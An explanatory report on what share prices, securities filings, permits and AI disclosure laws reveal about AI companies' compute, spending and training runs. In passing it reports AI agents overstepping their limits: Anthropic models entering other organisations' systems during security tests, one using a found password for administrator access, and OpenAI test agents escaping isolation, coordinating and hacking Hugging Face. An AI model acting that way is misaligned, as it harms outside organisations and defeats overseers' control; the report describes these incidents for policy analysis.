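Officials can't withdraw share prices that newspapers have already printed, as they can a tender posted online. In 1954 the economist Armen Alchian used share prices to work out the secret fuel of a new American hydrogen bomb. He worked at RAND, a research institute that advised the US military. He listed the metals the bomb might contain, looked up who produced them, and asked a stockbroker how those companies' shares had done. Only the Lithium Corporation of America's shares had risen sharply, so he concluded in a paper that the fuel was lithium. He was right, and RAND quickly made him withdraw the paper.

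*The stock market speaks* (Newhard, 2014) reconstructed the lost study from old newspapers. Lithium Corporation's shares rose from $5.13 at the end of 1953 to $8.88 just before 1 March 1954, when the United States first tested a bomb with lithium fuel. Three weeks later they were another 48% higher. They gained 28% over March as a whole, while the Dow Jones index of large companies gained 2.3%. The shares gained 461% over the year, compared with 61% to 64% for three producers of beryllium, thallium and thorium.

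Newhard knew the answer before he started, and a magazine had already suggested lithium in 1952, so his result doesn't show that share prices can reveal a secret nobody has guessed. Alchian also misremembered the share price in the December before the test as about $13, when it was about $5. But the method had a sound basis, because Lithium Corporation was small and depended on one metal. Newhard left out large companies such as DuPont because a single metal would hardly have moved their shares. Observers of AI have likewise learned a lot from companies that depend heavily on one customer.

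### What partners disclosed about OpenAI

Because OpenAI is still private, outsiders have learned about its finances mainly from leaks and from its partners' filings. Microsoft had invested more than $11 billion in OpenAI by September 2025. It used the equity method, under which an investor includes its share of the other company's profit or loss in its own accounts. In October 2025 Microsoft reported that OpenAI had reduced its net income by $3.1 billion in the three months to September. It put its stake at 32.5% before OpenAI's latest funding rounds and about 27% after them. An outsider could estimate OpenAI's loss in two steps:

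- Microsoft's share before tax = $3.1 billion / (1 − 0.21) = about $3.9 billion, assuming that the loss saved Microsoft tax at the federal rate of 21%.
- OpenAI's loss = $3.9 billion / 0.325 = about $12 billion.

With a stake of 27%, the estimate would be $14.5 billion. This estimate is rough because Microsoft's share of the losses may also have followed its contract with OpenAI rather than its exact stake.

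The OpenAI net loss implied by a Microsoft quarterly report is weak evidence of how much OpenAI spent on computing, because a net loss can include large accounting adjustments. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $16.3 billion, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026). Most of the loss came from revaluing debt that could convert into shares, and Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter. Someone who saw only its net loss through a partner's accounts could have wrongly inferred enormous spending on chips. Microsoft's next quarterly report could mislead in the opposite direction, because it showed a $7.6 billion gain from OpenAI, which had restructured but had not become profitable.

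Oracle's filings gave better advance notice. On 30 June 2025 the company told investors that it had signed a cloud contract worth more than $30 billion a year, with revenue starting almost two years later, in its 2028 financial year, which begins in June 2027. Oracle didn't name the customer. About three weeks later OpenAI and Oracle announced 4.5 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity, and the press identified OpenAI as the customer.

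CoreWeave, a neocloud, published its prospectus in March 2025. Microsoft accounted for 62% of its 2024 revenue. CoreWeave had 32 data centres with more than 250,000 Nvidia chips and about 360 megawatts of active power. A week later it signed a contract with OpenAI worth up to $11.9 billion and added the contract to the prospectus.

Analysts can also use CoreWeave's figures to check the method they use for permits. The figures imply at most 1.44 kilowatts per chip, while Epoch AI's usual allowances give 1.5 to 1.7 kilowatts for an H100, including cooling. The two are reasonably consistent, since CoreWeave also had older chips that draw less power, although CoreWeave and Epoch AI may define power differently.

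### Why a prospectus is better evidence than a post

A prospectus must include every material fact. The US Supreme Court held in 1976 that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Companies must judge an event that may never happen, such as a merger still under negotiation, by both how likely it is and how much it would matter.

Whether a fact is material depends partly on the company's size. In June 2026 SpaceX disclosed that Google would pay it $920 million a month for computing power. That is about $11 billion a year, which equals 59% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue but less than 3% of revenue at Google's parent company, Alphabet. Someone looking for a deal like this should therefore start with the smaller company's filings.

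Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue the company over a material falsehood or omission in its registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks selling the shares can also be liable unless they checked the facts with reasonable care. By contrast, investors who sue over a chief executive's social media post normally have to prove intent or recklessness.

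The SEC reviews what a company discloses but doesn't vouch for it. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulator has judged the document's accuracy or adequacy. The cover of SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has a similar one.

Statements about the future deserve less trust than statements about the past, because a company isn't liable just because a plan fails, as long as it believed what it wrote and warned investors properly. This is why SpaceX's *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026), a supplement to its main filing, surrounds its plans with pages of warnings. SpaceX could be liable for misstating its 2025 revenue, but not just for missing its target of launching orbital data centres as early as 2028.

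### xAI's spending and its unexpected tenant

SpaceX's prospectus, published on 20 May 2026, contained the first official public accounts of xAI, which SpaceX had absorbed earlier that year. SpaceX spent $12.7 billion on AI data centres and chips in 2025, according to Futurum's *SpaceX S-1*. In the first three months of 2026 it spent another $7.72 billion, or 76% of its total capital spending. At that pace, it would spend about $31 billion in 2026, almost two and a half times the 2025 figure.

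The AI business's operating loss grew from $1.6 billion in 2024 to $6.4 billion in 2025. That business includes the social network X as well as the Grok models, so an outsider can't tell from the total how much xAI lost developing models.

SpaceX claimed more than 1 gigawatt of "nameplate compute draw" at the end of March 2026. Nameplate draw is the maximum power the equipment is rated to use, not the power it actually uses. The figure also seems to cover all of the company's AI hardware, so it doesn't confirm Elon Musk's January post that Colossus 2 alone was running as a gigawatt cluster.

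Capital spending is another way to check the claim. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the $20.4 billion that SpaceX spent in those 15 months would pay for a little over half a gigawatt. The rest of the capacity could have come from spending in 2024 or from leased chips, so the claim is plausible, but the accounts alone don't prove it.

The prospectus also named Anthropic as a tenant at Colossus 1 and 2. Anthropic had agreed to pay about $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use computing power there, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX $1.25 Billion Monthly for Colossus Compute*. The air permit files for the turbines at the sites name only xAI and its affiliate, so someone who relied on them would have credited all of the computing power to Grok, when a large part of it was going to a competitor.

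The fees would come to about $45 billion over three years. But either company could end the contract with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic was firmly committed to less than $4 billion at any one time. Even so, by October further agreements between them had raised the total to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029.

### Deriving the price of a chip-hour

Google's contract with SpaceX gives enough detail for a rough price. The Next Web reports that the $920 million a month buys access to about 110,000 Nvidia chips, along with other processors, memory and related equipment. A month has about 730 hours, so:

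Price per chip-hour = $920 million / (110,000 × 730) = about $11.50

The same calculation for Anthropic's original contract, which covered roughly 220,000 chips, gives about $7.80 per chip per hour. Both prices are far higher than the 11 yuan (roughly $1.50) an hour that the blacklisted university in Xi'an paid to rent H200s. If Google is getting B200s, which have about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H200, it is paying around three times as much as the university for the same computing power.

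By Epoch AI's ratios, a B200 needs about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power, and building that capacity costs roughly $79,000, including the chip. Google's fee is about $100,000 per chip a year, so SpaceX would recover the construction cost in less than ten months.

Google called the deal "bridge capacity", which suggests that it needed chips urgently and couldn't build its own data centres in time. The count of 110,000 may also be misleading, because some Nvidia products combine two chips and companies easily mix up the units, as Crusoe's announcement about Abilene showed. If SpaceX counted each pair as one chip, the price would be about $5.70 per chip-hour.

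Google might also pay less than the contract's headline value of $30 billion. It could end the contract if SpaceX didn't provide the chips by 30 September, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026) adds that Google would pay a reduced fee while SpaceX brought the chips into service. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (2026), from the financial newsletter capefearadvisors, argues that the terms commit Google to less than $30 billion and that SpaceX must spend money on the equipment before Google's payments arrive.

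The full contracts could settle some of these questions, but outsiders often can't read them. The SEC requires a company to publish any contract on which its business substantially depends. But since 2019, a company has not needed the SEC's permission to black out terms that are not material and that it normally keeps confidential, though the SEC can demand the complete text later. Google, by contrast, had to persuade Oregon's environmental regulator before it could hide its generator list.

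### Why reports of Anthropic's commitments differ

Anthropic published its 318-page prospectus on 26 October 2026. Within three weeks, readers had seen four different totals for what it had agreed to spend on computing:

| Total | Date | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $542–567 billion | 26 October | $417 billion of contracts starting in 2026 or 2027, and $125–150 billion for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 |
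| About $800 billion | 28 October | Probably the same contracts, plus $125.2 billion of leases and up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Purchases and leases through 2045, including $213.8 billion with conditions or a right to terminate |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | An updated total for purchases and leases |

Forlini (2026) gives the lowest total in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. She describes the leases and the SpaceX deals but leaves them out of the sum. She dates the $417 billion of contracts to 31 December 2025. That may be a misreading, since Anthropic's financial year ends that day and companies often list contracts signed after year-end.

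*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. All of Forlini's items together total between $788 billion and $813 billion, which probably accounts for Mowshowitz's figure, provided that none of the items overlap.

The two later totals come from Anthropic's amendments. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) explains that the total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion of contracts without a fixed value. These may be an updated version of the $125 billion to $150 billion that Forlini included. If so, the total's rise of more than $300 billion in a week is the net result of removing one group of contracts and adding larger ones.

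These totals are all correct, but they count different contracts. Anthropic's commitments come to about $682 billion excluding contracts that have conditions or a right to terminate, and more than $1 trillion including contracts that have no fixed value. Some of the conditions depend on suppliers obtaining financing, buildings and permits, so a failed permit application in one state could eventually reduce the total.

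The payments Anthropic owes soon are more useful to an observer than the totals. Only half of its $900.9 billion in compute commitments falls due before the end of 2030. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $22 billion, so it has agreed to more than triple its spending within about a year.

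### Who supplies Anthropic, and how much power the money buys

The prospectus names Amazon, Google and Microsoft as Anthropic's main cloud suppliers. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion even if it doesn't use the capacity, with some exceptions. Anthropic moves work between Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's own chips, and chips from Nvidia and AMD, so an analyst can't assume that all of its sites use Nvidia hardware.

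Anthropic also disclosed a plan called Anthropic Direct, under which Anthropic will lease data centres from partners who find the land and power and then run the sites. The leases last five years and cost $125.2 billion before interest. Permits for these data centres may well be in the partners' names.

Turning these payments into an amount of power is difficult because the price varies so much between contracts:

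| Contract | Average payment a year | Power | Payment per megawatt a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and SpaceX, original deal | $15 billion | About 300 MW | $50 million |
| OpenAI and Oracle | Over $30 billion | 4.5 GW | At least $7 million |
| Anthropic and Amazon | Over $10 billion | Up to 5 GW | At least $2 million |

The Amazon figures come from Anthropic's announcement that it would spend more than $100 billion over ten years. Five gigawatts is a maximum, and Anthropic won't have all of it from the start, so the real price per megawatt is higher than these figures imply. The SpaceX price is suspiciously high, and the reason may be that the 300 megawatts cover only part of what Anthropic is renting.

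Thomas's estimate for Cleanview, that an AI data centre earns $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, lies between these extremes. Anthropic's $70.7 billion would pay for 6 to 7 gigawatts at that price, but only 1.4 gigawatts at the SpaceX price. Some of the money may also go towards equipment or capacity that starts later. A permit for generators is a much better guide to the power of a single site, even with the errors described earlier. Filings are more useful for showing who is paying and whether a company's spending is speeding up.

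Share prices seem to add little here. Forlini reports that Broadcom's shares rose 3% on the day of the prospectus, which lists Broadcom for up to $42 billion in potential financing. Unlike Lithium Corporation, Broadcom has many large customers and products, and a 3% rise is small enough to have other causes.

### What Anthropic told investors about future models

Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company delayed the work to improve its protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. It didn't say which model it had delayed or when.

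*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in an essay on 30 November. Pretraining of the next model would start in January instead of November, at least six weeks late, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as people intend.

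This may or may not be the delay mentioned in the prospectus. If it is, investors got a hint 35 days before the public announcement. But Amodei's essay was more useful to anyone tracking AI because it gave the months. No permit or grid request could have revealed either delay.

The prospectus also disclosed that four of Anthropic's models had accessed other organisations' computer systems during security tests, after a configuration error left the test environment connected to the internet. The unauthorised sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator privileges. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had deliberately tried to escape human oversight.

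Most risk disclosures in a prospectus are far less specific. Mowshowitz calls such filings "mostly repetitious boilerplate", though he adds that the important parts still matter. Lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of, because a warning can protect the company if something goes wrong. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) quotes a disclosure that training a frontier model can take weeks or months and cost "many millions of dollars". Readers learn almost nothing from this about a company that spends $5.6 billion on compute in a quarter.

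Readers can learn more from past events reported in a filing than from warnings about what might happen. Any AI company could warn that security measures "may" slow development, but a delay of more than a month is a specific fact about Anthropic. American courts have allowed investors to sue companies that described a danger as hypothetical when it had already occurred, which gives companies some reason to disclose real incidents along with the boilerplate.

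Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan for recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building better AI. The company apparently told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve this. The statement is valuable evidence of the company's goal, but it doesn't include a date or a measure of progress.

### Five months of private review

Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had taken the first formal step towards selling shares, and it confidentially submitted a draft prospectus that month. The prospectus became public on 26 October, 147 days after the announcement. Outside readers then had 24 days to study it before trading began on 19 November. The SEC requires companies to publish the prospectus at least 15 days before the road show, and they have little reason to publish it much earlier.

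Some of what Anthropic kept private during those months was already public elsewhere. SpaceX had disclosed the price of the two companies' original contract on 20 May, more than five months before Anthropic's prospectus appeared. Confidential drafts also become public eventually. SpaceX first submitted its *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026) as a confidential draft, but it is now on the public record, so researchers can compare it with the later versions to see what changed.

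The first public version of Anthropic's prospectus was also out of date. Its full financial results ended in June, almost four months before publication, and some critics accused the company of hiding a weak third quarter. Mowshowitz thought this unlikely because Anthropic would have had only 26 days to prepare the figures. He expected them in the next amendment, and they appeared a week later. Revenue had grown by 47% in three months, but an operating profit of $974 million had turned into a loss of $567 million, mainly because of short-term computing costs and accounting expenses.

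OpenAI has also filed IPO paperwork with the SEC, but confidentially, so the public can't read it. The company announced the filing on 8 June, saying it expected the news to leak (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). It had not decided when to sell shares and said that some things were probably easier to do as a private company. By 19 November, it was not planning to sell shares until 2027 (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*). Outsiders will therefore have to keep estimating OpenAI's finances from its partners' accounts for some time.

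Anthropic and SpaceX now have to keep reporting to investors after their offerings, but how often companies should report is disputed. In September 2025 President Trump called for reports every six months instead of every quarter, and the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, supported giving companies the choice. Companies that chose half-yearly reporting would still have to announce certain major events within days, but they would publish half as many sets of accounts. If Anthropic had reported half-yearly in 2026, its third-quarter loss would have appeared only as part of a total for July to December, which would not have been published until early 2027.

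## What the records leave out and what AI disclosure laws add

Permits and securities filings can show that a company has enough computing power to train a frontier model, but not that it has trained one. The new AI laws apply to the models themselves. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, that total includes the original training run and any later training of the same model.

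One building at OpenAI's Abilene site could reach that total in about two weeks. It has roughly 50,000 chips, each capable of 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips rarely work at full speed, so this calculation assumes 35% utilisation, a plausible figure for a large training run:

- Operations per second = 50,000 × (5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.35 = 8.75 × 10¹⁹
- Time = 10²⁶ / (8.75 × 10¹⁹) = 1.14 million seconds, or about 13 days

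Errors in the chip count hardly matter here. The building would need 14 days at the lowest estimate of 48,000 chips and 10 days at the highest estimate of 65,000. All eight buildings together would need about 40 hours.

A company could also train a model covered by California's law at a much smaller site. Reaching the law's threshold in 90 days takes about 7,300 of these chips, which need roughly 21 megawatts by the ratios Epoch AI used for Abilene. That is well below both FERC's 50-megawatt threshold for large power users and the 75 megawatts that Texas uses.

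### What the chips are doing, and for whom

A data centre needs the same permits whether it is training a model or answering users' questions, and its total computing power is a poor guide to the size of any one model. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $2 billion of it on serving users and $5 billion on research and training. Most of the $5 billion probably went on experiments and unreleased models. An analyst who assumed the whole budget paid for a single training run would have expected a far larger model than any OpenAI released.

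Training and serving are also becoming harder to tell apart from the hardware. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts huge numbers of practice problems and learns from its scores. Generating those attempts puts much the same load on the chips as answering customers.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how governments could check each other's AI work. They think it would be difficult to tell what chips are doing from their power consumption if the operator wanted to deceive the inspectors, though temporary access to the code would help. A researcher with a thermal camera has much less information than an inspector with a power meter.

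Permits can also point to the wrong AI company, as they did in Memphis, where Anthropic was renting computing power from xAI's owner. Even if the roughly 220,000 chips in the original contract were no faster than H100s, whoever was using them could reach 10²⁶ operations in about eight days. Either side could end the contract with 90 days' notice, so even an accurate list of tenants could be out of date three months later.

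SB 53 avoids this problem by requiring whoever trains the model to report. Companies that only supply the chips are exempt. For example, Oracle owns the chips in Abilene, but it doesn't have to tell California anything about the models OpenAI trains on them.

### Linked sites and better methods

Some companies already train one model in several places. Google reported in 2025 that it had trained Gemini 2.5 on chips in multiple data centres. That November, Microsoft announced that it had linked its Fairwater site in Wisconsin to a new one in Atlanta so that they could share training jobs. An observer who looks only at such a company's largest site will underestimate the largest training run the company can do.

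Scher and Thiergart worry about groups of as few as 5,000 chips. With the chips used in Abilene, such a group would need about 15 megawatts, well below FERC's 50 megawatts. Ten of these groups together could match one Abilene building and pass California's threshold in 13 days, or in 26 days if slow connections halved the chips' useful speed.

Training runs hidden across many small sites are, for now, mostly a problem for future treaties. Scher and Thiergart expect companies to keep using a few large data centres as long as large training runs are legal, and to spread them out only if they have something to hide. While that holds, an observer can add up the capacity of the sites a company is known to have linked.

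Better training methods cause a different problem, because they let a company build a strong model with little compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model in December 2024 for outsiders to calculate the size of the run. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text. V3 used 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

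Training compute = 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) = about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Training DeepSeek's V3 took 3% of California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. One Abilene building could do that much computation in about ten hours. With only a little more training, DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1, one of the best reasoning models available when R1 came out in January 2025. Neither permits nor a law with California's threshold would have singled out DeepSeek.

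Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance was falling about threefold a year. At that pace, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in January 2025 would take about a ninth as many in January 2027. A fixed compute threshold would then no longer cover some models as capable as those it was written to cover.

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definition. It must consider whether outsiders could verify that a company or model is covered. A definition based on chips or megawatts would be much easier to check from permits, but it would also cover a company that uses a large site only to recommend videos. The law's main duties also depend on a second test, yearly revenue above $500 million, which is already easy to check for any company that publishes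 accounts.

### Models that stay inside the company

Public records are least informative about models that a company uses but hasn't released. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident that building permits could not have warned anyone about. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, most of them running on an unreleased research model, and had switched off some safeguards for the test. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, got access to the internet together and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

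SB 53 addresses developers' internal use of their models, but mostly through reports that are not public. A developer must publish a transparency report when it makes a new frontier model available to others. For a model that only its own staff use, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

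The developer also has to report any "critical safety incident", which the law defines narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, meaning a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

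A company could plausibly argue that a break-in like the one in July falls outside all four categories. It could argue the same about the cases in which Anthropic models accessed other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic disclosed those cases in its prospectus, so the public may have learned more about them through securities law than it would have through AI law.

### What six disclosure rules require

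California, New York and Illinois have very similar laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that together they amount to a national standard, because developers offer the same models across the country. The European Union and China have their own rules, and the United States briefly had a federal one:

| Rule | What companies file, and when | What the public can read | What stays confidential |
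|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Safety framework, reviewed yearly; report with each new model; internal-use summaries every three months; incidents within 15 days | Framework and model reports, with redactions; yearly anonymised incident summary from 2027 | Internal-use summaries; incident reports |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar, but incidents within 72 hours; registration every two years | Similar, plus a list of registered developers; incident summary from 2028 | Similar, plus contact details |
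| Illinois, SB 315 (in stages from January 2027) | Similar to New York, but yearly registration and a yearly independent audit | Similar, plus a redacted audit report; incident summary from 2029 | Similar, plus the auditors' working papers |
| EU AI Act (since August 2025) | Notice within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations; technical documents on request | List of models with "systemic risk"; summary of training data | Technical documents, including training compute, time and energy use |
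| China's register (since 2023) | Safety assessment and registration before a public launch | Name of the service, company, province and date | The assessment |
| US executive order (October 2023 to January 2025) | Training runs above 10²⁶ operations; location and size of large clusters | Nothing | Everything |

California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it does not require developers to publish how many operations they used. The model reports it requires give the release date, languages, type of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers also include summaries of their risk assessments. A reader can infer that a covered model passed the threshold, but not by how much, or where the company trained it.

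Companies can redact parts of these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. These rules require more than a bare claim of secrecy, but companies still make the first decision about what to hide.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Developers must register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. By November the office was accepting registrations and the attorney general had set up a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

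Registration will help observers less than they might hope. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires a developer to give its business names, the addresses of its headquarters and New York offices, its contacts and its main owners. A private company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, but a publicly traded company must name only those who own at least half. New York will therefore learn more about the owners of OpenAI than about those of Anthropic, which went public in November.

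The statement doesn't have to include data centres. It might not include subsidiaries either, so it could omit names such as MZX Tech, xAI's affiliate in Southaven. It would not reveal Abilene DC 1, LLC, because that company belonged to Crusoe rather than OpenAI. The office must publish a list of the developers that have registered, but the law doesn't clearly require it to publish who owns them.

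New York's law could become more useful later. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the office consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. Without waiting for a new law, the office could try to require companies to report the compute used for each model or the sites they rent. A company might challenge such a rule in court, but no other state regulator covered here has such an explicit invitation to ask for more.

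**Illinois.** Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, as the first state law to require independent safety audits. Registration starts in 2027, and the safety framework and audit requirements start in 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to see the full versions of documents that the public sees only in part.

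Even so, the state may never see the whole audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to send the state only a redacted copy of the report, and allows the same redactions if officials ask for access, although the law firm Cooley says in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) that developers must give the state the report. Cooley warns developers that audit reports could become roadmaps for regulators, which gives their lawyers a reason to redact a lot. The auditor checks whether the company followed the law's safety and transparency rules, which don't require a compute total.

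The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring the facts that permits leave out. Companies must state in technical documents how much compute they used for training, how long training took, and the known or estimated energy use. The Act's compute threshold is a tenth of California's, so one Abilene building could pass it in about 32 hours. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold. The Commission can therefore learn about a model before its training is finished, but it must keep trade secrets in the documents confidential.

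China's register is easier for the public to use but less informative about frontier AI. It applies to generative AI services that could influence public opinion, and the internet regulator had registered 302 by the end of 2024. The published entries show which company has permission to launch which service, but not the chips or compute behind it. A company that develops a model only for internal use doesn't need to register it.

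President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the only one of the six rules that required disclosure of the location of computing clusters. It covered any closely networked cluster in one data centre if its peak speed was at least 10²⁰ operations per second, the speed of about 20,000 of the chips in Abilene. A single Abilene building has two and a half times that speed. The reporting duty applied to whoever acquired or possessed the cluster, so it could have covered a company such as Oracle.

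The Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal on 20 January 2025, before the department adopted a final rule. Only officials would have seen the reports, but the government would have had a list of large AI sites. Epoch AI's researchers have since had to assemble such a list from permits and satellite images.

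The state laws could also lose force. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that another of President Trump's orders directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". The firm thinks California's and New York's laws could be prime targets. Such a challenge would not affect permits, because states and counties issue them under environmental and building laws.

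### What a regulator could do with all the files

A regulator could start by looking for companies that should have registered and haven't. It could take the firms that appear as tenants in prospectuses or as chip buyers in news reports, check which have revenue above $500 million, and compare them with New York's list. Anyone could do much of this once the list is public. The regulator would still need to question the companies missing from the list, since a firm with enough chips may never have trained a frontier model. The fine for not registering is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, although the attorney general can seek much larger penalties for other violations.

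A harder task is to check whether a company has declared all its large training runs. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call the basic method "compute accounting". In simplified form:

Unexplained compute = total compute used − declared training, research and serving

A regulator could do the sum using energy. The 13-day run in an Abilene building would use at most about 47 gigawatt-hours, because the building draws up to about 147 megawatts. Suppose a company declared only that run, but the building's meter recorded 150 gigawatt-hours over three months. The regulator would then know that about 100 gigawatt-hours had been used for something else. That energy might have gone to answering customers' questions, and the company could support that explanation with its usage records.

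Outsiders can't do this with public estimates because the errors are too large. A company with 100,000 of the same chips, running for 90 days at 35% of peak speed, would do about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI's error margin for IT power, a factor of 1.4 either way, gives a range from 1.0 × 10²⁷ to 1.9 × 10²⁷. The difference between those totals would be enough for nine training runs at California's threshold.

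If the regulator had purchase records and meter readings that cut the error to 5%, its estimate would be uncertain by only about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, and a hidden run at the threshold would be just large enough to notice. The regulator would still need to know how heavily the chips had been used, which only the company knows.

The utility's meter would not record power from xAI's turbines in Southaven, so a regulator would need the plant's own output or fuel records. Another obstacle is that the sites examined most closely here are in Texas, Tennessee and Mississippi, none of which has passed a law like SB 53. Officials in New York can read a Texas air permit online, but that doesn't entitle them to a Texas utility's confidential usage data.

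Sharing is easier in the other direction because New York's office may pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and these documents stay exempt from the state's public records law. Narayan proposes sending them to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. California and Illinois could then use the summaries to check whether a developer had described the same risk consistently, though an environmental regulator would have little use for them.

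Regulators could use securities filings for the same kind of check. If a prospectus describes models getting into other organisations' computers and the company's quarterly summary doesn't mention it, a regulator can ask why. If a company tells investors that it will triple its spending on compute, the regulator can ask which new models it expects to train. The company may have a good answer in either case, but all three state laws prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except for honest and reasonable mistakes.

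### Where verification researchers put open sources

Researchers who study treaties on AI don't think much of public records as proof. Baker and colleagues, most of them at RAND, describe six ways for one country to check another's large-scale AI work:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data travelling between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
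- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

They describe satellite images and open-source information as "less robust mechanisms" that could supplement these.

They want a country to be able to verify four things about another: that its declared models came from the declared training, that those models have the properties claimed for them, that the chips in its known data centres were used for nothing else, and that it has no hidden data centres. Permits and images can help to find buildings, which is part of the fourth task, but they contribute little to the other three, which require information about the models, data and code.

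Scher and Thiergart prefer to track AI chips through the supply chain "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers", though they don't rank open sources. Few companies make the chips, so governments have fewer places to watch. Inspectors could then count chips at declared sites and install cameras to make sure that none leave. This requires access to the buildings but no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart think it could start immediately.

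Most of the stronger methods are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that people could get around the chip features and external devices until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need much less preparation, and both studies rate them as promising. California already protects some whistleblowers, and Illinois will from January 2027, but both laws mainly cover staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An electrician who noticed that a company had secretly linked two data centres would probably have to rely on general employment laws.

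These rankings are based on an opponent with a government's resources and a strong wish to hide. An American company that needs customers, lenders and a grid connection is much easier to observe. Permits can therefore be useful for watching OpenAI even though they couldn't expose a secret Chinese programme, and their success in Abilene doesn't show that they could be relied on to verify a treaty.

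### The case for records that anyone can read

The best reason to use public records is that they already exist and the company can't refuse to take part. A state building registration, free to read, gave the completion date of Abilene's first data hall a year in advance. By contrast, SB 53 relies on each company to assess its own risks, summarise them and decide what to redact. Regulators can compare public records with the company's account, and journalists and neighbours can use the same records to check the regulators.

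Public records also put legitimate secrets at less risk. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs it. A device that intercepts data between chips carries all of these risks. A list of diesel generators may help a competitor guess the size of a building, but it can't be used to steal a model.

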